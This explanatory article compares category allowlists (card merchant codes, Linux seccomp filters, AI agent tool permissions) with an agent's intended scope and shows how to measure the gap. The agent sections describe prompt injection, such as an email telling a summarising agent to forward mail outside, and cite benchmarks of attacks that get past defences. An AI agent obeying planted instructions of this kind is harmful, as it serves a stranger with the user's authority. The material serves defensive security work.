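# How well category allowlists match what an agent is meant to do

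## What a category allowlist is and how it decides

A category allowlist is a list of permitted kinds of action. The system that enforces it allows any action of a listed kind and refuses everything else. For example, a delivery company that sends couriers to buy groceries for its customers may give each courier a company payment card that works only at grocery shops. Operating systems use allowlists to limit which requests a program may make, and developers use them to limit which tools an AI system may call.

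The courier is an agent in the broad sense of a person or thing that acts on another's behalf under a limit. A program and an AI system with tools are also agents in this sense.

The company wants the courier to buy the items on one customer's order and nothing else. The intended scope of a task is the set of actions that the person in charge would accept as part of it. The bank that approves the payment has never received the customer's order, so it cannot check a purchase against it. It can check what kind of shop is charging the card, so "grocery shop" stands in for "this customer's groceries".

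The actions an allowlist permits overlap with the intended scope but do not match it exactly. A courier whose card works at a supermarket can also use it to buy dinner for their own family. That purchase is excess permission, an action that the allowlist permits and the intended scope does not include. The customer may also have asked for flowers, and if the supermarket has none, the card will not work at the florist next door. The limit is better when the permitted actions match the intended scope more closely, which depends partly on how the decision works.

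### A card payment

Four parties besides the courier take part in the purchase. The merchant is the shop. The acquirer is the shop's bank, which signs it up to take cards. The issuer is the bank that provides the courier's card. The network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the two banks.

In *Seeing like a network*, Zmuda follows such a purchase through the systems of Increase, a company that supplies card infrastructure to other businesses. When the courier taps the card, the shop's terminal sends an authorization request, a standard message seeking approval for the payment, over the network to the issuer. In Zmuda's example, the request carries an amount of $145.50, a merchant identifier, the name "SAFEWAY STORE 0021" and the number 5411. That number is the merchant category code (MCC), a four-digit code for the kind of business charging the card. The issuer finds 5411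 on the card's list and approves the payment. If the courier had stopped at a self-service fuel pump instead, the request would have carried 5542, and the issuer would have declined it.

The company can store its list with the issuer in advance, and the issuer then approves or declines most purchases automatically. The company can also have its own server check each request as it arrives, but the server has only about four seconds to answer while the terminal and the network wait.

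By default, the request contains no information about the goods. The code describes the business, so a trolley of groceries and a flat-screen television from the same large store produce the same code. Some transactions carry itemized data, though Zmuda describes support for it as inconsistent. Visa, a card network, stated in *Protecting legal commerce* (2022) that it cannot tell which items a customer buys, whatever the merchant's code. It wrote this when campaigners hoped to track gun sales through a new code for gun shops.

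Acquirers assign the codes under the networks' rules. Visa's merchant data manual (2025) bases the MCC on a merchant's primary business, measured by annual sales. A shop that sells mostly books, along with stationery, newspapers and music CDs, gets the bookshop code, so the issuer sees a CD bought there as a bookshop purchase. A shop with several lines of business may, and sometimes must, use a separate code for each. A flower shop inside a hotel, with its own name and till, gets the florist code.

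Other codes describe how a merchant sells. Visa's direct marketing codes, for example, cover merchants that sell by catalogue or telephone, whatever the product. Some codes cover only one company. Zmuda notes that 3000 is assigned to United Airlines alone, while a corner café, a food truck and a hotel banquet hall can all share one restaurant code. The codes on a card's allowlist can therefore differ widely in how much they permit.

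The card networks created the codes to help set prices and only later were they used to control spending, which helps explain the unevenness. Zmuda dates the codes to the 1970s. Each time a customer pays by card, the merchant's bank pays the cardholder's bank an interchange fee, and Zmuda says the networks wanted to set it higher for riskier trades, such as jewellers, than for bakeries. The Green Sheet, a payments trade publication, also connects the codes with merchants' risk, but it places their assignment alongside the move from paper receipts to electronic terminals in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the date is less certain than the purpose. Visa based the descriptions on an existing industrial classification, often merging several of its entries into one code.

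### A system call filter

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls files, memory, network connections and devices, and an ordinary program can reach them only through requests to the kernel, called system calls. Each kind of system call has a number. Linux has more than 300 kinds, and most programs leave a large share of them unused.

The unused calls are a risk because each one leads into kernel code that may contain a bug. In *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation*, Zhan, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a 2017 flaw in the Linux code that handles network packets. An attacker who has taken over a program reaches the flaw through two system calls. If the program doesn't need one of these calls, its operator can block it so that the attacker can't reach the flaw that way, and the program will still work.

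Linux does the blocking with a facility called seccomp, short for "secure computing". A program, or the software that launches it, installs a filter, and the kernel then runs the filter on each call before acting on it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the filter receives the call's number, its arguments and other data, including the processor architecture. The filter's verdict determines whether the kernel carries out the call, refuses it with an error code, ends the program, logs the call and lets it through, or passes the decision to a supervising program. If several filters disagree, the kernel follows the highest-ranking verdict, and ending the program ranks above all the others. Any new process the program starts inherits the filter.

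Many system administrators encounter seccomp through Docker, which runs programs in partly isolated "containers". Docker's default filter is an allowlist: it rejects every system call with a "permission denied" error unless the call is on a list. The list leaves out only around 44 calls, including those that reboot the machine, set its clock or load new code into the kernel.

Like the card issuer, a seccomp filter can't see some details of what it approves. An argument to a system call is often a pointer, the memory address of the actual value, and the filter cannot read what is stored there. File names are passed this way, so the filter can forbid opening files altogether, but it cannot permit one file and refuse another by name. The designers chose this restriction because a program could otherwise give the filter a harmless file name and swap in another before the kernel acted. The kernel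 documentation warns that filtering "isn't a sandbox". It reduces how much of the kernel a program can reach, but other mechanisms have to control what the program does with the calls it is still allowed to make.

A system call number is a more reliable label than a merchant code, which a bank assigns by judgment, because the kernel uses the number itself to choose which operation to run. But some machines accept calls under more than one convention, and the same number can refer to different calls under each. A filter that does not check the architecture first may let through a call that its author meant to block.

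### An AI agent's tool call

A language model produces text, so it depends on the software around it to act on anything outside the conversation. That software gives the model descriptions of the available tools, such as a web search, an email sender, or a shell that runs commands. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request that names the tool and supplies its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The surrounding software, or a server belonging to the model's developer, carries out the operation and returns the result to the model, which may then request another.

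A tool permission is a rule saying which tools an AI agent may call. When the model requests a tool, the software checks the tool's name against the rule before running it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that each action should be authorized separately at this point. By then, planning steps, retrieved documents and earlier tool results may have influenced what the model is about to do, and a broad approval at the start of the session doesn't account for them.

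In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, an allow rule lets a tool run without approval, an ask rule makes the software stop and ask the user for approval, and a deny rule blocks the tool. The software looks for a matching deny rule first, then an ask rule, then an allow rule, and applies the first match. A broad deny rule therefore overrides a narrower allow rule. For example, if a deny rule covers every command for Amazon's cloud service, an allow rule for one harmless listing command has no effect.

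According to Docker's *Permissions*, the company's agent software uses the same three settings but checks deny rules first, then allow, then ask. A call that matches both an allow rule and an ask rule would therefore run without asking anyone under Docker's order, but wait for a person under Anthropic's. Copying a rule list from one product to the other can change which calls need a person's approval.

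Either scheme is a category allowlist only if it refuses calls that no rule mentions. In Anthropic's developer toolkit, such a call can go to a function that the developer writes. In Docker's software, the session's "safety mode" determines what happens to it. If the function or mode approves these calls, the rules amount to a list of exceptions.

AI agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, a weakness that the courier and the ordinary program mostly lack. A stranger plants instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. For example, a user asks for a summary of the day's emails, and one email contains an instruction to forward the others to an outside address. Surapani and colleagues describe this as borrowed authority, since the stranger has no right to use the user's email account but the agent does. A check on tool names will not catch the forwarding if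 the agent has permission to send email. Anyone who can put text in front of the agent may then be able to use excess permissions that a well-behaved agent would never have used.

### Why people limit by category

The category is a rough substitute for the task in all three settings, and people keep using it for practical reasons. There are only hundreds of merchant codes and hundreds of system calls, while nobody could list every acceptable purchase or sequence of calls in advance. Comparing a number or a name with a list takes almost no time and requires no understanding of the task, so the check can run before the act. Stopping a payment or an email at that point is easier than getting it back. The check also needs no extra labelling, because the payment message, the system call and the tool request each carry a label already.

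An auditor can also read the result. The classic argument for controls of this kind comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), whose page of design principles Levchenko was still giving to students in 2017 (*Principles*). The paper advises keeping a protection mechanism small and simple, because ordinary use does not reveal its mistakes. People doing their normal work do not attempt access that should be blocked, so someone has to inspect the mechanism to find where it wrongly allows access.

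The same reasoning favours listing what is allowed over listing what is forbidden. If an entry is missing from an allowlist, the agent cannot do its work and somebody soon complains, whereas a missing blocklist entry leaves the agent with access it should not have while everything appears to run normally.

Their best-known principle is least privilege: an agent should hold only the authority that its present task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder give two main reasons. An accident or error can then do less damage, and when someone suspects misuse of a privilege, there are fewer programs to investigate. A category allowlist moves an agent towards least privilege and usually stops well short of it. The courier's card is much safer than an unrestricted one, yet it still covers every item in every grocery shop, when the job was one order from one customer. (The paper also defines the capability, an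 unforgeable ticket to one particular object, which grants access without going through categories.)

A category allowlist can go wrong in four ways. Two come from incorrect labels, and the other two can happen even when every label is correct.

- Misclassification: an action or a merchant carries the wrong category label, by error or by design, as when a shop trades under a false merchant code.
- Self-reported category: the label comes from the party it describes, or from someone relying on that party's word.
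- Misuse within a permitted category: the label is true and the list permits it, but the task did not call for the action.
- Over-blocking: the list refuses an action that lies inside the intended scope.

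## Writing down the intended scope and measuring the gap

The person in charge should write down the intended scope before looking at any merchant codes or tool names. Otherwise the available categories can influence the description, so that "paper and toner for the office" becomes "anything a stationer sells".

### Stating the scope

A usable scope covers the operation, object, recipient, amount, time and purpose. The table lists these for an agent that buys office supplies with a company card, and compares each with what the bank can learn from the merchant code.

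| Part | Written scope | What the merchant code reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Buy goods; no cash withdrawals | Partly: cash machines have their own code |
| Object | The paper, toner and pens on October's order | Nothing |
| Recipient | Any shop that delivers to the office | The kind of business |
| Amount | Up to $200 per purchase | Nothing |
| Time | 1 to 31 October | Nothing |
| Purpose | To restock the office, not anyone's home | Nothing |

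The payment message also carries an amount and arrives at a known time, but a list of merchant codes makes no use of either.

Online services have the same problem. OAuth is the common standard for letting one program use a person's account with another service. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that its permissions cover a kind of operation but not the details. If a user asks an agent to "transfer $100 to Bob", the bank can check only whether the agent may make transfers. It has no record of the amount or recipient the user intended, or that the user wanted only one transfer. A spending cap doesn't supply these details, so under a $500 cap the agent could still transfer $499 when the user asked for $100.

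Some details have no fixed value when the user sets the task. In "pay a quarter of my Citi balance", the amount depends on a figure that the bank will report later, so the scope has to include the calculation.

In 2023 the IETF, which sets internet standards, published Rich Authorization Requests, a format for detailed permissions. In one example, a program asks permission to pay €123.50 to "Merchant A" at a particular bank account. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma and colleagues object that each call would need its own permission, so the user would again have to confirm every step.

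Companies rarely set an employee's access this narrowly. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), they settled for access by role because setting up a person's access afresh for every task would have been too much work. An AI agent's task already arrives as text, so software can work out a set of permissions each time someone assigns work.

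A written scope still leaves doubtful cases. One way to find them is to take an action the task needs and change one part at a time. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test security software for AI agents. In one task, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, and the correct action raises standing order 7 from 1,100 to 1,200. The variants include entering a different amount, reading a different file, and redirecting another standing order to a stranger's account. The person in charge can decide whether to allow each variant and add those decisions to the scope.

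Another variant is to check the account balance. The task doesn't need this, so the *Ajar* tests count it as excess, although many users wouldn't mind. *SkillScope* (2026) also treats an action as excessive if the user's request doesn't authorize it or if the task can be completed without it. The intended scope is wider, because it includes whatever the person in charge would accept.

It is easier to test whether a task needs a permission than whether the permission is acceptable. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a method that runs a coding task with all the requested permissions, then again with one removed. If the agent still produces correct work, the task did not need that permission. A denied action does not count as a failure, since the agent may find another way to complete the task. The method can mislead when either of two permissions would be enough. The agent succeeds when either one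 is removed, so both look unnecessary, although it needs one of them.

### How accurately people grant permissions

People who know what they want from an agent may still grant it the wrong permissions. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this in a user study reported in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026). They recruited 205 US adults through an online research platform and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant, in scenarios covering eight areas of life, including travel, health and finance.

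Each participant answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool. They could choose to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time or always refuse. In five questions, the researchers included data that the tool did not need. Every question carried a warning that the assistant or the tools might collect unnecessary data.

No participant got every decision right, and only 18.7% were right about at least 90% of the data types. Sharing too much was a more common mistake than sharing too little. Only 3.0% of participants never shared unneeded data, while 8.9% never withheld data the task needed. Nine in ten participants shared too much in at least 15.4% of their decisions.

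The researchers also asked participants which data each task needed. Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, and more than a third of the time even when they knew it didn't. A clearer statement of the task might therefore have prevented some of the oversharing, but not all of it.

What participants shared also depended on the kind of data. They withheld a child's name in 65.1% of requests and passport information in 54.0%, but they unnecessarily shared the name of an online workspace in 88.9% of cases.

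The study compared these decisions with the researchers' own list of what each tool needed, which makes the refusals hard to interpret. Refusing to share a passport number is not a mistake if the person would rather lose the booking, and Wu and colleagues suggest that some refusals were deliberate. The oversharing is harder to dismiss, because participants had answered questions about privacy at the start and were shown a warning. However, the situations were imaginary, and people may behave differently with their own data.

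Language models also make both kinds of mistake. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked models to read 120 computing tasks and list which files an agent should be able to read, change or run. Leading models often left out access the task needed and granted sensitive access it didn't need. More reasoning made each model more consistent in its own kind of mistake. A list can be both too strict and too loose, so making it stricter or looser overall will fix only one of the problems.

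### The gap as a comparison of sets

A little notation makes the two errors precise. Let A be the set of all actions the agent could attempt, and let S be the part of A that lies inside the intended scope. A function c gives each action a its category, c(a). If L is the set of permitted categories, the allowlist permits the set

P = { a in A : c(a) is in L }.

- Excess permission is P \ S, the actions that are in P but not in S.
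- Over-blocking is S \ P, the actions that are in S but not in P.

In the earlier courier example, buying dinner for the courier's own family falls in P \ S, and buying the customer's flowers at a florist falls in S \ P.

The system that enforces the list looks only at c(a), so it must give the same answer to every action in a category. The Polish computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak studied this situation in the early 1980s. His theory of rough sets describes how to approximate a set when some of its members look identical to things outside it. It brackets the set from both sides:

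- The lower approximation of S contains every category that lies wholly inside S.
- The upper approximation of S contains every category that has at least one action in S.

A list that permits only the lower approximation has no excess permission, but it blocks every acceptable action in the other categories. Extending the list to the whole upper approximation permits those actions, along with the unacceptable ones in the same categories. The list can match S exactly only if the two approximations are the same, meaning that no category contains both acceptable and unacceptable actions.

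For purchases, the lower approximation (the set of categories that contain only intended actions) is usually empty. Every grocery shop sells something not on the customer's order, so a card with no excess permission could not be used at any of them. System calls can be easier to classify, since a program's request for the current time may be acceptable however the program uses the answer.

The two approximations also don't account for how often an unacceptable action occurs or how much harm it does. They treat a category with one unacceptable action in a million the same as one where half the actions are unacceptable. To choose between these categories, the person in charge needs to know the frequency and harm of the unacceptable actions in each.

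### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. An agent buys office supplies from stationers, a general online marketplace and electronics shops. Each month it needs to make 100 purchases and attempts another 100 outside the intended scope. Blocking a purchase the office needs costs $10 in delay and extra work, and allowing an out-of-scope purchase costs $50.

| Kind of shop | Needed purchases | Out-of-scope attempts | Monthly cost of refusing | Monthly cost of permitting | Cost of permitting if attempts are 20 times rarer |
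|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationers | 70 | 5 | $700 | $250 | $12.50 |
| Marketplace | 20 | 60 | $200 | $3,000 | $150 |
| Electronics | 10 | 35 | $100 | $1,750 | $87.50 |

A card that works only at stationers costs the company $550 a month: $250 for out-of-scope purchases and $300 for the 30 needed purchases it blocks. A card that works at all three kinds of shop blocks no needed purchases but costs $5,000 a month.

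The best list changes if out-of-scope attempts are twenty times rarer. Allowing only stationers then costs $312.50, nearly all of it from blocked purchases, while allowing all three categories costs $250. The task and the categories haven't changed, so a description of the task isn't enough to choose the best list.

The rule for each category follows from the last three columns. Suppose a category has n needed purchases and m out-of-scope attempts. Blocking a needed purchase costs b, and letting an out-of-scope one through costs h. Refusing the category costs n × b, and permitting it costs m × h. The company should therefore permit the category when

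m × h < n × b, or equivalently m / n < b / h.

Here b / h is 10 / 50, so a category is worth permitting if it has fewer than one out-of-scope attempt for every five needed purchases. Stationers pass, with one attempt for every fourteen purchases. The marketplace would pass only if its out-of-scope attempts fell from 60 a month to below 4, and electronics shops only if theirs fell from 35 to below 2.

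The company can apply the rule to one category at a time because the total cost is the sum of the category costs. This assumes that blocking a purchase in one kind of shop does not shift it to another. If the office can easily buy the same toner from a stationer, blocking the marketplace costs less than the table shows. If the agent also shifts its out-of-scope purchases to the stationer, the block prevents fewer of them.

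The company could also have the agent ask a person before it buys anything. *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (2026) describes an extension of Pawlak's rough set theory that uses costs to sort cases into accept, reject and a boundary region in between. Its example is a bank deciding on credit applications.

Suppose the person always answers correctly. If each question costs $2 of their time, asking about all 200 purchases costs $400 a month, which is cheaper than using any list without questions. At $4 per question, asking costs $800 a month, and the company does better with a card that works only at stationers.

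### When an attacker chooses the action

Average rates are useful when out-of-scope attempts come from habit or accident, but they can be badly wrong when an attacker chooses the action, for example through prompt injection. Even if the records show three marketplace attempts a month at $50 each, an attacker who learns that the card works there can make the agent buy something much more expensive.

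Suppose an attacker gains control of the agent once a month and there are no other out-of-scope attempts. The worst purchase the attacker can make costs the company $400 at a stationer and $2,000 at either of the other kinds of shop. Allowing only stationers now costs $700 a month, including the $300 for blocked purchases, and allowing all three kinds of shop costs $2,000.

The rule for single categories no longer works, because the attacker's damage depends on the worst action the whole list permits. Once the list allows the marketplace, adding electronics shops does not increase the worst loss, and it saves $100 in blocked purchases. Blocking only one of the two gives no protection against this attack.

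A clean record is weak evidence of safety for a related reason. Sharma and colleagues explain in *Ajar* that a model may ignore a planted instruction and never attempt the attacker's action. The test then records a failed attack, even if the security software would have allowed the action and a later attacker could still use that permission.

### What finer categories and better labels can fix

Errors can arise because categories are too coarse, labels are false, or the purpose of an action can't be determined from the action itself. Each of these needs a different remedy.

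A category may be too coarse, mixing acceptable and unacceptable actions that differ in some detail the system could read. In the rent example, the needed payment and the attacker's payment use the same tool but have different account details. Finer categories, or rules about such details, can separate them.

In *Ajar*, Sharma and colleagues gave each of 97 tasks an allowlist of the tools it required. These lists permitted every needed call, but also 35.5% of the excess calls, weighted by harm, and 99 of 609 attacks. Allowlists that also specified the exact details of each call permitted 0.2% of the weighted excess and one attack, but let through 91% of the needed calls. The researchers wrote the detailed lists from the benchmark's solutions, so these results show what is possible for someone who already knows the right actions.

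Finer categories have practical limits. *Beyond OAuth* points out that the number of categories multiplies with each added detail, amounts must be divided into ranges, and some values become known only while the agent is working.

An electronics shop that falsely trades under a stationer's code will pass a check for stationers. Narrower codes do not help, because the shop can claim a false narrow code as easily as a false broad one. The remedy is to verify the label against evidence that does not come from the party it describes.

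A the record of a purchase may not show its purpose. An agent can buy the same toner from the same shop at the same price for the office or for a printer at home. The category label is correct in both cases, so verifying it does not reveal the difference. Finer categories do not help either, because the bank receives the same details for both purchases.

*SudoBench* (2026) tests language models on pairs of requests, one authorized and one not. Without information about who authorized what, a model cannot tell the two requests apart. Models carried out both requests in 55.2% of pairs, carried out neither in 34.4%, and handled both correctly in only 5.8%.

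The missing information has to come from outside the action, for example from the order the agent is filling. Formal theories of purpose likewise use the plan an action belongs to. In *SudoBench*, adding two kinds of context raised the models' security score from 40% to 86%. Their score for completing authorized work stayed between 61.0% and 63.2%, so the context mostly helped them refuse.

When a test reveals an error, the tester should first check whether the label is correct. If it is, the tester should look for a recorded detail that distinguishes the action from those that should get the opposite answer. If there is no such detail, a longer list of categories won't help.

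### What to measure and report

Evaluations of a limit should report excess permission, false denials and user burden together, because a system can do well on one or two of these and badly on the rest. A card that refuses everything has no excess permission, but it also blocks the purchases the agent is meant to make. Letting the card work everywhere removes those false denials but allows purchases outside the intended scope. A system that asks a person about every action may keep both errors low while making the agent pointless.

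To measure excess permission, the tester tries actions outside the intended scope and records which ones the limit permits. A simple count gives an unnecessary look at a calendar the same weight as a payment to a thief. In *Ajar*, Sharma and colleagues give excess actions weights of 1, 3, 9 or 27, depending on whether someone can undo the action and whether it affects other people or money. The score is the total weight of the permitted excess actions divided by the total weight of all excess actions tried. For example, if a limit permits three harmless reads (weight 1 each) and blocks one irreversible payment (weight 27), it scores 3 / 30, or 10%. If it blocks the reads and permits the payment, it scores 27 / 30, or 90%.

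The score depends on a judgment about harm, and sometimes no ranking is clearly right. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) built tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services, then looked for the smallest set of permissions that would cover each task. Among tasks built from related operations, about 30% to 33% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google tasks had at least two candidates for the smallest set, neither of which contained the other.

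For example, an agent that needs to read project information in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, can use either of two permissions. One lets the agent change data and covers 286 operations across 10 services. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations across 27 services. The better choice depends on whether the company worries more about damage or leaks.

Official risk levels can hide such differences. Microsoft gives the same risk level to two permissions that both cover one of Xu's tasks, although one reaches 355 points in its system and the other 11. A report on a limit should therefore include both a score and a list of the most serious excess actions.

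**False denials** are needed actions that the limit refuses, measured as a share of all needed actions tried. The report should also give the share of tasks that can run without any false denials, because one refusal may stop a task. In the *Ajar* tests, a defence called CaMeL allowed 70% of the required calls in an average task, but allowed every required call in only 37 of 92 tasks. The tests also count refusals of calls that a task could use but did not need, and the rates for these refusals ranged from 9% to 42% across four defences.

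*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) combines completion and excess in a measure called safe success. A run counts only if the agent finishes the task correctly without exceeding the authority the task needs. On a set of 206 tasks, a small model completed 65.5% of its runs before special training, but only 61.7% of all runs were safe successes. However, a low safe success rate does not show whether the agent did too much or failed to finish.

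**User burden** includes how often the system asks a person to decide and how long each answer takes. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and found that limiting this burden was one of the main concerns.

Automation can reduce the number of decisions people have to make, but automating more of them may lead to more mistakes. Wu and colleagues predicted participants' later decisions from their earlier answers with 85.1% accuracy. When the system made only its highest-confidence predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but people still had to make about three-quarters of the decisions themselves.

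Users may also answer less carefully when they are asked often. Tu and Tu cite a finding by Anthropic that users accepted about 93% of permission prompts. This could mean that nearly all the requests were reasonable, or that users had stopped reading them. A tester can find out by mixing some out-of-scope requests with the genuine ones and counting how many of them users approve.

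## Choosing the categories and building the list

After writing down the scope, the person in charge has to turn it into a list that a bank, a kernel or an agent's software can check. Someone setting up a company card has to use existing merchant codes, but a software developer can sometimes design the categories too, which can remove errors that no choice from an existing set would fix.

### Inherited and purpose-built categories

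Anyone who filters Linux system calls inherits a set of categories from the kernel. Kernel developers added the calls to give programs new functions, not to make filtering easier, so several calls may do nearly the same job. A program can open a file with `open` or `openat` and run another program with `execve` or `execveat`. Blocking only one of a pair achieves little, because an attacker can use the other.

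*SysPart* (Rajagopalan, Kleftogiorgos and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect with 535 samples of shellcode, the short pieces of code that attackers run after taking over a program. Its filter for the Nginx web server blocked at least one call that the attack needed in 54% of the samples. The figure fell to 30% when the analysis allowed for attackers switching to an equivalent call.

OpenBSD, a Unix-like operating system whose developers concentrate on security, has categories designed for limiting programs. A program calls a function named `pledge` and lists the groups of operations it will need from then on. The groups include:

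- `stdio`: using memory, reading the clock, and reading or writing files that are already open
- `rpath`, `wpath` and `cpath`: opening files to read them, opening files to write to them, and creating or deleting files
- `inet` and `dns`: making internet connections, and looking up internet names
- `proc` and `exec`: creating new processes, and running other programs

According to OpenBSD's manual, the developers chose the groups by studying many existing programs. A group therefore corresponds to a job that programs commonly do, and one system call can belong to several groups. For example, a program may use the same call to open a file for reading or for writing, but it needs `rpath` to read and `wpath` to write. The `dns` group lets a program look up a name without letting it connect to arbitrary machines, although both jobs use the same network calls.

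OpenBSD's `cat` command, which prints the contents of files, pledges only `stdio` and `rpath`. A reviewer can see at once whether those two groups suit the job. *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (Canella, Werner and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that automatically produced a list of 18 system calls for a Linux version of `cat`, which is much harder to judge by eye.

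The groups have drawbacks. A developer has to add the `pledge` call to the program's source code, and each group contains operations that a particular program never uses. `rpath` also lets `cat` open any file its user may read, not just the one the user asked to print.

Developers of AI agents can often design the categories themselves, because they write the tools. A tool that runs shell commands is a category that covers almost everything the computer can do, while a tool that only reads bug reports covers little beyond that. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle risks in agent products, found that many of them defined each tool's purpose and scope to give their agents fewer ambiguous options. Doing so also makes a list of permitted tools more precise.

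### Deriving a list for a program

The best measurements of how allowlists are built come from system call filters. Most cover plain lists of permitted calls, though some filters also check a call's arguments or the order of calls.

The simplest method is for someone who knows the program to write the list by hand. That person has to know every system call the program makes, including those made by third-party libraries. Canella and colleagues say that because of this effort, seccomp has mostly been used in software built to isolate other code, such as browser sandboxes. Docker's default list spares its users the work, but it blocks few calls because it has to suit almost any program.

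**Static analysis** examines a program's code, without running it, to work out what the program could do. Canella and colleagues' tool, Chestnut, can analyze either source code or a compiled program. It finds every instruction that makes a system call and identifies the call. It then maps which functions can call which others, and permits every system call the program could reach through those calls.

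Sometimes the function a program calls next is determined only while it runs, so the analysis has to include every function it might call. Chestnut's source-code version includes every function that takes and returns the right types of data, so the allowlist contains system calls that the program will never make.

The researchers tested Chestnut on 18 programs. It blocked an average of 302 (86.5%) of the 349 system calls in their version of Linux when it worked from source code, and 288 (82.5%) when it worked from the compiled program. Of 175 known kernel flaws that attackers exploit through system calls, the average list protected against about 64% with source code and 62% without it.

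Ten of the 18 programs were small utilities such as `ls` and `cat`, which raised those averages. For the eight larger programs, the lists made from source code blocked between 30% and 63% of the flaws, averaging 38%. Nginx, which faces the internet and is much more likely to be attacked than `ls`, was near the bottom of that range at 32%.

To see how many unnecessary calls the lists permitted, the researchers ran each program through its test suite or a range of settings and recorded the calls it made. Chestnut's source-code list for Nginx permitted 105 calls, of which the tests used 48. For mutool, a program that handles PDF files, the list permitted 61 and the tests used 16. Some of the unused calls may still be necessary, because the tests did not run all of each program's code. For FFmpeg, a video tool, the tests ran only 59% of the lines.

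Static analysis can also miss calls. When Chestnut analyzed the finished program, it missed 13 calls that the database sqlite3 made in testing, which the researchers attributed to gaps in their prototype. Two commands in the version-control program git failed because they start other programs, which inherit git's filter and may need calls that git itself does not. The researchers fixed both problems by adding calls they had recorded. They also ran a website on a filtered copy of Nginx for six months, and the filter blocked no calls in about 100,000 requests.

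**Recording** means running a program, logging its system calls and permitting only those. The resulting list is usually shorter, but it leaves out any calls the program needs only rarely.

Using static analysis, Rajagopalan and colleagues found that four servers could call `execve`, which runs another program. None of the servers called it when run with default settings. The researchers then read the code and found that each server had a use for the call. Apache and Lighttpd can use it to run scripts for a website, Nginx uses it to replace itself with a newer version, and Redis uses it to restart in debugging mode.

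A recorded list for Nginx would therefore work well until someone tried to upgrade the server while it was running, which requires `execve`. But permitting `execve` would let an attacker who took over the server start any program on the machine. Which list is better depends on whether live upgrades are part of the intended scope, and the operator has to decide that because more analysis or recording can't settle it. If the operator is willing to stop the server for upgrades, `execve` can be left off the list.

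Records can also carry past misuse into a new list. If staff used last year's office card to buy their own headphones, a list built from the card statements will include electronics shops. Someone should compare each recorded category with the written scope before permitting it.

Zhan and colleagues combine static analysis with a check while the program runs. Their system permits the calls that static analysis finds, but treats some as suspicious because the program rarely makes them or because they depend on an uncertain link. When the program makes a suspicious call, the kernel examines the chain of functions that led to it and refuses the call if the chain does not match the program's code. This check lets the program keep its rarely used functions while making it harder for an attacker to misuse the same calls.

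### Separate lists for start-up and service

A server starts by reading its settings, opening network ports and launching worker processes, then spends nearly all its time answering requests. If a single list applies the whole time the server runs, it has to permit the calls for both kinds of work even while strangers are sending the server data.

Nginx, for example, uses the call `clone` to create worker processes at start-up. A 2013 flaw in Nginx let attackers take over a process that was serving requests, and a kernel flaw from the same year let anyone who could use `clone` attack the kernel. A filter that takes effect after start-up can block `clone`, so that an attacker who has taken over an Nginx process cannot use the kernel flaw. But a filter that applies for the program's entire run has to allow `clone`, because Nginx needs it to start.

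SysPart, a tool by Rajagopalan and colleagues, finds the change of phase automatically. It looks for the loop in which the server spends most of its time, uses static analysis to find the system calls reachable from there, and installs a filter just before the loop begins. On six servers, the filters allowed between 85 and 104 of the 451 system calls the researchers counted in Linux 6.3.1, blocking roughly 77% to 81%. Depending on the server, the filters made between 36% and 78% of 36 known kernel flaws unreachable.

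Separating start-up from serving accounted for little of the reduction in calls. For Memcached, SysPart's list for the serving loop was 13 calls shorter than its list for the whole main program. The difference was four calls for Nginx, and there was no reduction for Apache. Uncertain links were again the main obstacle, because the analysis often could not rule out that the loop would reach a function meant for start-up.

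Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues (2026), in *SysComb*, got a larger reduction by running the test suites of nine servers and recording separate lists for starting up, waiting for connections, serving a request and shutting down. The developer marks where the code moves from one phase to the next. The list for serving requests was on average 21% shorter than a single list recorded over the server's whole run.

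The start-up list cannot shrink in this way under seccomp, because a running program can tighten its filter but not loosen it. The first list therefore has to include everything that any later phase needs. SysComb can also work without this restriction if the kernel switches to the list for each phase. In that mode, the start-up list was 35% shorter than the single list, and the list for waiting was 48% shorter.

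If a program can move to a wider list, an attacker might make it jump to the phase with the most useful calls. SysComb therefore records which phases normally follow one another and blocks any other change.

The separate lists also protected better against attacks. Rossi and colleagues counted how many of the nine servers each kind of list protected against each of 45 kernel flaws. For 17 of the flaws, the serving list protected more servers than the single list did. It also stopped 98 more of the 535 shellcode samples for the average server, a 28% improvement.

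All nine servers passed their test suites with the recorded filters in place, but the researchers had used the same suites to make the lists, which weakens this evidence. The suites covered about 79% of the code on average, and rerunning them cannot reveal a call that only the untested code needs.

### Deriving a list for an AI agent

An AI agent chooses its tools as it works, so there is no fixed program to analyse to find out which ones it will need. Its next task may also be quite different from its last. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarize the open bug reports in one project, but one common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every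 project the user can reach. A narrower token would be safer, but it might not let the assistant fix the code if the user asked for that next.

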